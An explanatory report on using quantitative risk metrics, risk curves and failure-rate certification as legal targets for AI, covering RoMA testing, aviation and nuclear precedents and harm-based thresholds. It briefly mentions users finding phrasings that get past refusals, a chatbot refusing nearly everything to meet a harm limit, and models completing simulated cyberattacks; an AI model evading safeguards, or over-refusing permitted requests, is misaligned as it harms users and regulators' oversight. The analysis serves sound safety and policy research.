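# Quantitative risk metrics as regulatory targets for AI behaviour

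## What a risk curve is and how a law could use one

Quantitative risk metrics for AI are numbers that summarise how often a system fails, or how much harm its failures do, under stated conditions. Some researchers want to write such numbers into law, because most AI laws require risk to be acceptable without specifying how much is allowed. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a company that develops a high-risk AI system (such as one for policing, education or medical devices) must reduce the risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act specifies neither, so the company supplies both. *Article 15* also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", without giving a figure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027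 for the uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The same gap exists outside Europe. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compared European, Chinese and American rules and concluded that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found that the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the pledges that AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave open how to do them. The Californian law does set a threshold for severity, counting a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't specify how probable such an event may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

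There are at least two exceptions. One is a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which Levy and Perl's survey omits, though it covers three Chinese regulations. The standard requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to breaches of privacy. The other exception is a footnote in the European Union's rules for automated driving systems. It gives an "indicative" ceiling of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that its vehicles carry no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

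### Risk, metrics and curves

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The idea goes back to safety engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions about what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts this kind of result with a qualitative assessment, which usually ends in an adjective such as "small". The word "acceptable" in a statute is also qualitative unless someone attaches a quantity to it.

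A risk metric condenses the list into one number with a unit and stated conditions, such as deaths per year or harmful replies per thousand requests. A common choice is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size and adds the results. *Risk Curve*, a chapter in the Dutch university TU Delft's online textbook, describes a system with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people, with a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the other kills 100, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. Expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year, and each accident contributes half. A system whose only accident kills one person, with a probability of 1 in 5 per year, would also score 0.2, though few people would regard the two systems as equally dangerous.

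Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason. They preferred "probability and consequence", and wrote that one number is "not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk". They proposed a risk curve instead. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity, adds up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the chance of harm at or above each level. In the Delft example, the chance of an accident with 10 or more deaths is 1.1% a year, and the chance of one with 100 or more is 0.1%. The area under the curve gives the average, but the average is not enough to reconstruct the curve. Because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, Kaplan and Garrick recommended a family of curves rather than a single one.

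All of this assumes that the metric measures the right thing. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is rare, and if 2 in every 1,000 moles were malignant, a program that always answered "benign" would also be right 99.8% of the time, but it would miss every cancer. Plain accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm, so a company that reports it has already taken a position on which errors matter.

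### Four kinds of curve

Kaplan and Garrick's curve has severity on the horizontal axis, but in the broad sense a risk curve plots a risk metric against any variable. Four versions are relevant to AI.

A frequency-severity curve shows how often harm of at least a given size occurs. When harm is measured in deaths, engineers call the plot an F-N curve, and some regulators draw a line across it to mark where risk becomes unacceptable.

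Another kind of risk curve plots the failure rate against the strength of a disturbance or pressure, such as glare on a car's camera, typing errors in a question, or insistence from a user who wants a forbidden answer. Even a small disturbance can raise the failure rate. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

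A risk-coverage curve is informative for systems that can decline to answer. It plots the error rate on answered questions against the share of questions answered. A system that answers only the easiest tenth of its questions may make almost no errors but be of little use.

The last version plots the chance of at least one failure against the number of uses, to show how small risks accumulate. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance after *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 63% chance of at least one failure in its first 1,000 uses, and a 99% chance in its first 5,000. Independence is a strong assumption for AI, because millions of people may use copies of one model with the same faults.

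### What a law could do with a curve

A regulatory target is a level of a metric that the law requires a system to meet. On a risk curve, the target can be a point, such as a maximum failure rate at one specified strength of pressure, or a line that the whole curve has to stay under. A law could also use measurements without setting a target.

A measurement can trigger further duties for a developer while allowing the system to stay in use. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit, describes thresholds as points beyond which additional safeguards become necessary. Most existing triggers for AI use proxies for risk. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers' own safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of a model's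 ability to do things such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that a test of ability shows that a capability exists, but does not measure the probability or severity of the harm that might result.

A law can instead set a limit and keep any system that exceeds it off the market. The standard example comes from aviation. The OECD cites the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. China's 90% requirement is a much looser limit, since it tolerates a fault in one out of ten sampled outputs. A chatbot could meet a limit on harmful output alone by refusing nearly everything. To prevent this, the Standardization Administration of China's assessment method uses one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse.

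A disclosure rule requires the least of developers. The EU AI Act requires companies to declare a high-risk system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The buyer, such as a hospital or police force, then decides whether the figures are good enough. A full curve suits disclosure particularly well because each buyer can read it at the point that matches its own conditions, whereas setting a limit requires someone to choose that point in advance.

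A company can also use a curve to persuade a regulator where no fixed limit exists. TU Delft describes a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay, built on soft soil in an earthquake zone, whose owner had to show that the risk of a spill into the bay was small enough. The project team plotted the site's calculated risk beside that of engineering works around the world. The regulator accepted the comparison, which assumes that society already found the risks of those other works tolerable. AI developers have no similar set of long-accepted systems to use for comparison.

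Limits on measured results are outcome rules, which set what a system must achieve and leave the means to the developer. Process rules set what the developer must do, such as keep records, assess hazards, train staff and appoint someone to supervise. In the Chinese standard, the 90% requirement is an outcome rule, and the rule that staff who label training data may not review their own work is a process rule. Aviation also uses both. Levy and Perl present it as the model for outcome regulation, but DO-178, the software standard they praise, prescribes a traceable development process, and the one-in-a-billion figure comes from requirements on the aircraft system as a whole.

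Levy and Perl describe current AI standards as almost exclusively process-based and want outcome standards to complement them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the European standards now in preparation will include outcome standards. They expect the standard on accuracy to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics but to let the company set the acceptable level, partly because scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. A company can follow every step of a process rule and still release a dangerous product, while an outcome rule works only if the outcome is measured well.

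### Confidence bounds

No tester can try every input, so every measured failure rate comes from a sample. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs, drawn at random from those the system will meet, and sees 10 failures. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate may be higher, because the sample may, by chance, contain unusually few failures. A 95% upper confidence bound allows for this, and here it is about 1.7%. If the tester repeated the test many times, bounds calculated this way would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. More testing brings the bound closer to the observed rate. With 100 failures in 10,000 inputs, the observed rate is still 1%, but the bound drops to about 1.2%.

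A law can apply its limit to the observed rate or to the bound, and the choice affects which systems pass. The Chinese requirement applies to the sampled proportion, so a service that scores exactly 90% on the sample passes, even though its true rate may be above or below 90%. Levy and Perl would certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable failure probability, which they write as δ (delta). The developer must then make up for the uncertainty by testing more or building a system with some margin. Even so, at 95% confidence, up to one in twenty systems whose true rate is just above the limit will pass, and Levy and Perl accept that the law has to allow for such cases. The amount of testing needed also grows steeply as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

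A confidence bound accounts only for chance in how the test inputs were sampled. If those inputs differ from the ones the system receives in use, the bound can be narrow and wrong. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of melanoma, which looks different in different populations, so when test images under-represent a group, neither the score nor its confidence interval is reliable for people in that group.

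### An example of crossing curves

The following figures are invented. Two chatbots, A and B, receive ordinary inputs and high-pressure inputs, in which the user insists, misleads or keeps repeating a refused request. A is excellent on ordinary inputs but poor under pressure. B is mediocre on ordinary inputs but does better than A under pressure.

| | Failure rate, ordinary inputs | Failure rate, high-pressure inputs | Overall rate if 5% of inputs are high-pressure | Overall rate if 20% are high-pressure |
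|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1% | 8% | 0.50% | 1.68% |
| System B | 1% | 2% | 1.05% | 1.20% |

A system's overall failure rate is the average of its rates on ordinary and high-pressure inputs, weighted by how common each kind is. If 5% of 10,000 inputs are high-pressure, A fails on about 10 of the 9,500 ordinary inputs and 40 of the 500 high-pressure ones, or roughly 50 in all. B fails on 95 and 10, or 105 in all. If 20% are high-pressure, A fails more often than B, with 168 failures to 120. The two systems fail equally often when about 13% of inputs are high-pressure.

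The last two columns differ only in the assumption about users, which can't be seen from a single overall failure rate. If a law permits an overall failure rate of 1.5%, both systems pass with the 5% mix, but only B passes with the 20% mix. Whoever composes the test set can therefore decide the result without changing either system. Levy and Perl use the same kind of sum in their framework, with "exposure weights" that estimate how often each condition will occur in use. For a new product, those estimates are based on little evidence, and the mix can shift after release, for instance if users share phrasings that get past refusals.

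A regulator could avoid the weights by capping the failure rate for each condition separately, such as at 1% for ordinary inputs and 5% for high-pressure ones. B would then meet the caps and A would not, whatever the mix of inputs. But the rule would exclude A even from settings where pressure is rare and A would fail half as often as B. Publishing both rates instead of capping them would avoid this, but the buyer would then have to know how often its own users' inputs are high-pressure.

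The overall figure also doesn't show how severe the failures are. If a failure under pressure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B would be about twice as safe, even with the 5% mix.

### The main views

Levy and Perl argue that a public authority should set an acceptable failure probability and certify only systems shown to stay within it. A second approach bases the limit on expected harm, so the permitted failure rate falls as the damage from each failure grows. Opponents of numerical targets would rely on duties of care and outright prohibitions instead.

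The dispute is partly about whether anyone can define safety, trust and epistemic robustness precisely enough to measure them, and whether tests before release can detect very small risks. Epistemic robustness is roughly how well a system stays accurate and signals its uncertainty when questions are reworded, misleading or pressed. The dispute is also about who decides what risk is acceptable, whether a measurement stays reliable once companies must meet targets based on it, and how a regulator or court turns a number into an enforceable duty.

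## The case for certifying AI systems to a fixed failure rate

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can choose how often its own system may fail, run the tests and judge the result. Levy and Perl would divide these tasks between the developer and a public authority, which they argue would give "acceptable risk" a meaning that outsiders could check.

### The two stages

In the first stage, the authority sets two parameters. The acceptable failure probability, δ, is the highest rate at which the system may produce outputs outside its certified behaviour. The operating domain, which Levy and Perl write as ε, is the range of variation the system has to tolerate, such as glare, sensor noise or different phrasings of a question. Regulators and developers would work out the domain together from the conditions they can foresee.

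Levy and Perl regard the choice of δ as a value judgement that engineering and test data cannot settle. They compare it to setting a speed limit. People still die on roads where everyone obeys the limit, and a society that sets one accepts those deaths in exchange for mobility. An explicit δ would make the same kind of choice public, but the certificate would be worth little if the people affected had no reason to accept how the authority chose the number.

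In the second stage, the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, which must not exceed δ. The testers treat the system as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. Inspectors of aviation or medical software can read the source code and trace what each part does, but a neural network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that no one can read in this way. Researchers have mathematically proved safety properties of some small networks, but the computation becomes unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the network's internal values, which companies usually keep secret.

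Levy and Perl see several advantages in a pass-or-fail test. An independent body can repeat it with the same δ and ε, and the result will either support or invalidate the certificate. Oversight logs and lists of responsible officers contain no prediction that a repeat test could refute. The developer can rerun the test after updating the system, so a regulator without specialist staff can still supervise the new version. The test also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Much of that burden now falls on users, through disclaimers, and on human overseers, who tend to defer to fast automated systems.

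### How RoMA estimates the chance of a failure

For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on two statistical tools that Natan Levy helped to develop. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced a way to estimate how often small random disturbances make a classifier go wrong. A classifier is a network that chooses among a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" and "truck", and gives each label a confidence score. Such errors can be so rare that counting them would take too many samples. RoMA therefore uses near misses, in five steps:

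1. The tester takes one input, such as a photograph, and makes many copies (usually 1,000), each with a small random disturbance.
2. The network classifies every copy, and the tester records the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
3. A standard statistical check, the Anderson–Darling test, shows whether these scores are consistent with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
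4. If they are not, the tester applies the Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scores by raising them to a chosen power, and repeats the check. If the scores fail again, RoMA returns "Fail" instead of a number.
5. If the scores pass, the tester uses their average and spread to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a chosen confidence threshold. This area, known as the tail probability, is the estimated chance that a random disturbance will cause a confident mistake.

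In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 disturbed copies of a single photograph. The highest confidence in a wrong label averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold at 0.6 and ignored less confident mistakes, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low. By their calculation, 95.91% of disturbed copies would stay below the threshold, so the chance of a confident mistake was about 4%. (Levy and Perl write this threshold as δ too, but it has nothing to do with the acceptable failure probability.)

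RoMA needs few samples because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution even beyond the range observed. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations above the average, but a sample of 1,000 scores rarely includes a score more than four standard deviations above it. The Anderson–Darling test can therefore show that the distribution fits the observed scores, but not that it holds in the range where very rare failures would occur.

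### How gRoMA covers a whole category

A RoMA score describes a single input, but a regulator wants to know how the system handles pedestrians or stop signs in general. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to categories. The tester draws a sample of inputs from one category, runs RoMA on each input that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. The tester then adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

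The case for testing categories separately is good, because a single average can hide differences between them. In their earlier work, Levy and Katz found that random disturbances caused confident mistakes in 2.9% of cases for cats but only 0.6% for trucks. They suggest that a regulator could set a stricter limit for recognising stop signs than for parking signs.

The 2023 trial used 100 images for each of ten categories. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes. The margin of error was five percentage points, so for ships the guarantee only rules out failure rates above about 5.5%. The guarantee also assumed a limit on how widely the scores of individual images could vary. If they could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, Hoeffding's inequality would give no useful guarantee from 100 images. The result also holds only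 if the images are representative, and an expert in the field may be needed to judge that.

A more basic problem is that gRoMA measures less than a certificate would promise, because it leaves out any input that the network gets wrong before the tester disturbs it. The network in the trial was 93.7% accurate, so it misclassified about 6% of ordinary test images, and none of those errors lowered its scores. The result is a bound on the failures that disturbances add, although Levy and Perl describe it as an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. A regulator would need a separate limit for ordinary errors.

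### How accurate the estimates have been

Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact calculations. They report that its estimates deviated by less than 1% from the true values on networks of about 300 neurons built for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which contains the comparison, doesn't support this claim. RoMA produced estimates for the five ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes, but the exact algorithm did not finish on any of them within 24 hours, so there were no true values to compare the estimates with.

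The agreement to within one percentage point comes from six smaller, artificial networks. Their true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%, so none resembled a system that anyone would certify. A one-point error is small at those rates, but it is ten million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit. It can also change the verdict under a loose limit. RoMA's estimate for the network that failed 10.6% of the time was 9.64%, so a regulator with a 10% limit who relied on the estimate alone would have wrongly passed it.

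These results support RoMA as a fast way to compare small classifiers whose failures are fairly common. They provide no evidence about its accuracy for rare failures.

### What happens when the scores aren't normal

The method's weakest assumption is that scores are normally distributed. In Levy and Katz's experiments, this held for only 1,282 of 10,000 images before the Box-Cox transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result for between 82% and 90% of its queries. Returning "Fail" for the rest is safer than returning a misleading number, but averages across a test set then leave out those images, which may not be typical.

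Typing errors were harder to handle because the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, a Google language model, that they had trained to label sentences as positive or negative. They imitated typing errors by replacing single characters, making 500 variants of each of 500 sentences. The estimated robustness was 94.44% for one version and 93.94% for the other. The number of possible replacements was limited, so they could also test all of them, in 1,821 sentences. The estimates were still close to the true values, which were 94.61% and 93.84%.

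Levy and Perl conclude that RoMA can be accurate even when the scores don't follow the distribution it assumes, but they accept that it then provides no formal guarantee and can't support a certificate. The close match in the experiment also doesn't show that RoMA could estimate rare failures from such scores, because about 6% of the altered sentences caused a failure, which is common enough to count directly.

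They suggest either narrowing the operating domain until the scores become normal or testing every possible input within a limited range, although the work required for exhaustive testing grows exponentially. For language, they suggest replacing words with near-synonyms instead of altering characters. In the BERT experiments, this produced normal scores for 75% to 82% of sentences.

One objection is that users will make typing errors whether or not the certificate covers them. Levy and Perl reply that the authority can certify part of the domain and label the rest as uncertified, and that it can require full coverage for high-risk uses. They also want researchers to publish a list of the systems and disturbances for which the method works, with human oversight and provisional safeguards for the others. This is a reasonable answer if the regulator can restrict use to the certified conditions,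 but it would leave much of the ordinary use of a public chatbot uncertified.

The two-stage scheme can also work without RoMA. If the authority chose a moderate limit, such as 1%, a tester could count failures directly. About 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1%. This calculation does not assume a bell curve. It also works for systems that write free text, if someone can decide which answers count as failures, whereas RoMA requires a fixed set of labels with confidence scores.

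### A design for emergency braking

Levy and Perl illustrate the whole procedure with an automatic emergency braking system, in which a neural network has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow a δ of one failure in a billion operating hours from aviation and treat it as a budget to divide among three conditions. Sunlight or headlights can dazzle the camera, scratches can damage its lens, and an ageing sensor adds random noise. Their formula for the total risk is:

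*P*<sub>total</sub> ≈ Σ *ω*<sub>i</sub> × *P*(failure | *ε*<sub>i</sub>) ≤ δ

Here *ε*<sub>i</sub> is one of the conditions, and *ω*<sub>i</sub> is its exposure weight, meaning how often the car encounters it. Noise has a weight of 1 because it is always present. Levy and Perl describe scratches as less frequent but more likely to cause a failure when they occur. They give no numbers for glare or scratches, so the figures below are invented to show how a regulator might divide the budget.

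| Condition | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All conditions | | | 1.0 |

The developer would then collect images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, add simulated glare, scratches and noise, and run RoMA on each image. gRoMA would combine the results into an upper bound to compare with δ. If the network failed, the developer could see which condition had exceeded its budget, retrain it on, for instance, particular angles of glare, and repeat the test. This is an advantage of the design, since a company learns more from a failed budget than from a single overall score.

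The result can depend on the assumed mix of conditions, as with the two chatbots. If glare took up 20% of driving time instead of 5%, the total in the table would rise to 1.9 failures per billion hours, and a car that had met every individual limit would exceed δ. The sum also treats the conditions separately, although glare on a scratched lens may be worse than either problem alone.

Levy and Perl also compare two figures in different units without converting them. RoMA estimates the chance of a mistake per disturbed image, while δ is a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as an independent failure, the network could misread only about one image in 100 trillion to meet δ. The real requirement would be looser, because a car can recover from one bad image, but someone would have to work out how much looser.

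The example is hypothetical. Levy and Perl report no test results for a braking system and did not certify any deployed system. They list a trial on a real system, with recertification after software updates, as a priority for future work.

Even a successful trial would leave some dangers outside the certificate. RoMA models accidental disturbances, so it doesn't measure resistance to a hacker or to a user who searches for a phrase that defeats a safeguard. Levy and Perl defend this limit as deliberate and consistent with how aviation engineers treat component failures. For conditions outside the operating domain, such as extreme weather, they propose a monitor that detects the change and triggers a safe fallback. *Right-to-Act* (2026) adds that a certificate covers a system's behaviour over many cases but doesn't determine whether a particular decision should go ahead, and it proposes a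 check before each decision.

### The aviation precedent

Aviation provides the best evidence that a public authority can set a numerical limit on failures in a complex machine and keep it in force for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower limits for failures with worse consequences in its 2024 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a small number of people about once in 10 million, and one that could kill many about once in a billion. The values date from the Concorde programme, and the FAA has kept them because the resulting safety record remains acceptable.

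The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident statistics. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or four per 10 million hours. The new objective was to get below one per 10 million. The last step, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, assumes that about 100 different failures in a large aircraft could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective among them leaves one per billion hours for each.

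Levy and Perl take this history as evidence that experts and regulators can agree on a number and that an industry can then design systems to meet it. They admit that AI often lacks a comparable starting point. Uses such as emergency triage have no accident record or public consensus from which to derive a limit, so the authority would have to build that consensus itself.

Aviation engineers seldom observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate directly. They calculate it by combining the rates of separate failures. In one FAA example, a hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time and a second failure occurs once in a million hours. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A braking system that depended on one neural network would break this rule,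 however well the network scored in tests. A system closer to aviation practice would combine a network that meets a more modest limit with independent backups.

The FAA describes the calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting the required failure rate isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For software and other systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts process rules such as DO-178. Aviation is therefore a strong precedent for public limits on failure, but a weaker one for certifying software by statistical testing alone.

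The FAA publishes standard probabilities for some flying conditions, such as 1 in 100 per flight hour for icing with unusually large droplets. Where it has no accepted figure, the manufacturer has to justify its own or assume that the condition is always present. In the braking example, a similar table of probabilities for glare and damaged lenses would stop carmakers from choosing the exposure weights that suit them.

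### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators adopted numerical risk assessment more slowly. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which traced the sequences of faults that could lead to an accident and estimated their probabilities. The accompanying press release put the yearly risk of a person living near a plant being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion.

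The study attracted heavy criticism, and after letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. The group praised the general method and called it the best available tool where the data were adequate. But it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The data were often thin, and the analysts could not quantify common causes that could disable several parts at once.

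In a policy statement that January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the estimate of overall accident risk unreliable, but it supported wider use of the method in regulatory decisions. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of small faults and operator errors. The study had identified such sequences as a major source of risk while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks.

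Numerical limits became part of nuclear regulation later. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* presents the nuclear industry as a model for AI because the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable and the operator must prove that its plant complies. It puts the American thresholds at one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release of radiation per million reactor-years. France allows core damage only a tenth as often. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

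Supporters of certification can fairly argue from this history that regulators should start before their estimates are good. The Reactor Safety Study exposed its assumptions to criticism, and its method remained in use after its estimate of overall risk was rejected. But in 1979 the commission told its staff to use the study's components where the data and methods were adequate, and it didn't regard the overall estimate as reliable. Levy and Perl's certificate would depend on such an estimate from the start.

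## The case for deriving limits from expected harm

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage the failures do, and it can leave out misuse. A chatbot that writes working malware for a criminal has followed its instructions, so a reliability test would record no failure. Some researchers would therefore start with the amount of harm society is willing to accept and work back to limits on what a model can do and who can use it.

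### From acceptable harm to limits on models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out this idea in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. They would use computing power, one of the two proxies for risk now in use, only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They consider the other proxy, a model's abilities, a better guide because testers can measure abilities with much less uncertainty than risk.

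Their proposal combines risk thresholds with tests of ability:

1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold. It might state that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack above a certain size by more than a given number of percentage points.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the routes from a model's abilities to harm and estimates how likely each step is.
3. The analysts work out how capable a model could be before the estimated risk passed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.
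4. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold. A developer whose model reaches it has to add the safeguards.

Decisions about a particular model would then rest mainly on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform these decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A company could even keep a capability threshold that looked too lax on its own risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them. A risk threshold therefore constrains decisions much less than δ does in Levy and Perl's scheme, where a system that exceeds δ gets no certificate.

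Whoever sets a risk threshold must also choose a baseline. For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would count only the harm that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market. If a company may also include the models it expects its rivals to release, every company can argue that its own model adds little, and all of them can behave recklessly.

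The number also depends on how many hazards it covers. American regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards from rocket launches, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new number is higher, but the total permitted risk hardly changed because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

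The main argument for risk thresholds is that they are defined in terms of harm itself. A capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or fail to restrict a harmful one. Risk thresholds also allow comparisons between dangers. If a company measures cyber risk and biological risk in the same unit, it can see whether it is tolerating far more of one than the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a threshold.

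A threshold commits a company to acting on its risk estimates instead of filing them away. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't see a worrying estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit applies to harm, the company can still look for cheaper or better safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing fast.

The most serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that has committed to a limit it can't change may also be tempted to understate the risk instead, and the uncertainty makes this hard to detect. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors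 to judge separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor can control the overall estimate.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has far too many uses for its developer to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this, and would concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm, with no other company between the developer and the damage. They also accept that setting any threshold requires difficult judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life, but reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

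### How SaferAI connects tests to harm

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to link test scores to harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance, preferably a yearly probability of a stated amount of damage. It treats this tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among a model's abilities, much as Levy and Perl divide δ among glare, scratches and noise.

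Developers then use two kinds of measurement to apply the risk tolerance to a model. Key risk indicators, such as scores on tests of hacking ability, are proxies for danger. Key control indicators, such as how many times a month users get past a filter, are proxies for how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the test score together determine the minimum level of control, and a developer that can't reach it has to pause development.

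In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must protect it to a specified security level, so that the probability of it causing $500 million in damage stays below 1% a year. They admit in a footnote that linking scores to probabilities of harm remains difficult. Without that link, the 60% threshold is no better founded than one that a company picks by intuition.

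Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate the link in six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber examples give 560 combinations, which they cut to a manageable set by asking which are realistic and where AI would help most.
2. **Break each scenario into parts.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
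3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This relies on past incidents and expert review.
4. **Choose key risk indicators.** A suitable test has to be relevant to the scenario, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough to distinguish between the best models.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts consider a task from the test and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a degree of confidence, discusses the answers with the others, and may then revise them.
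6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time.

The last step produces points on a risk curve, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage.

Expert judgement is the main input, and its quality has been tested only to a limited extent. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but he was a single expert, and the check concerned risk without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyber risk models, but the panel of nine experts estimated the effect of AI for only one. For the other eight, language models stood in for the experts, and one person checked their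 answers for implausible values.

### A calculation for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to look for minimum standards for every company. Companies' own thresholds differ so much that similar abilities can require safeguards under one company's policy but not another's. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

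Anterola and colleagues calculate the yearly harm that AI adds as:

Extra harm = Σ (*N*<sub>AI</sub> × *P*<sub>AI</sub> × *h*<sub>AI</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub> × *P*<sub>0</sub> × *h*<sub>0</sub>)

*N* is the number of attempted attacks per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the damage from a successful attack. The zeros mark the values without AI. The sum covers ten kinds of attack, from phishing to disrupting critical infrastructure.

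The total without AI comes from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out the theft of intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI came to only $16.6 billion in 2024, but many victims never report a crime.

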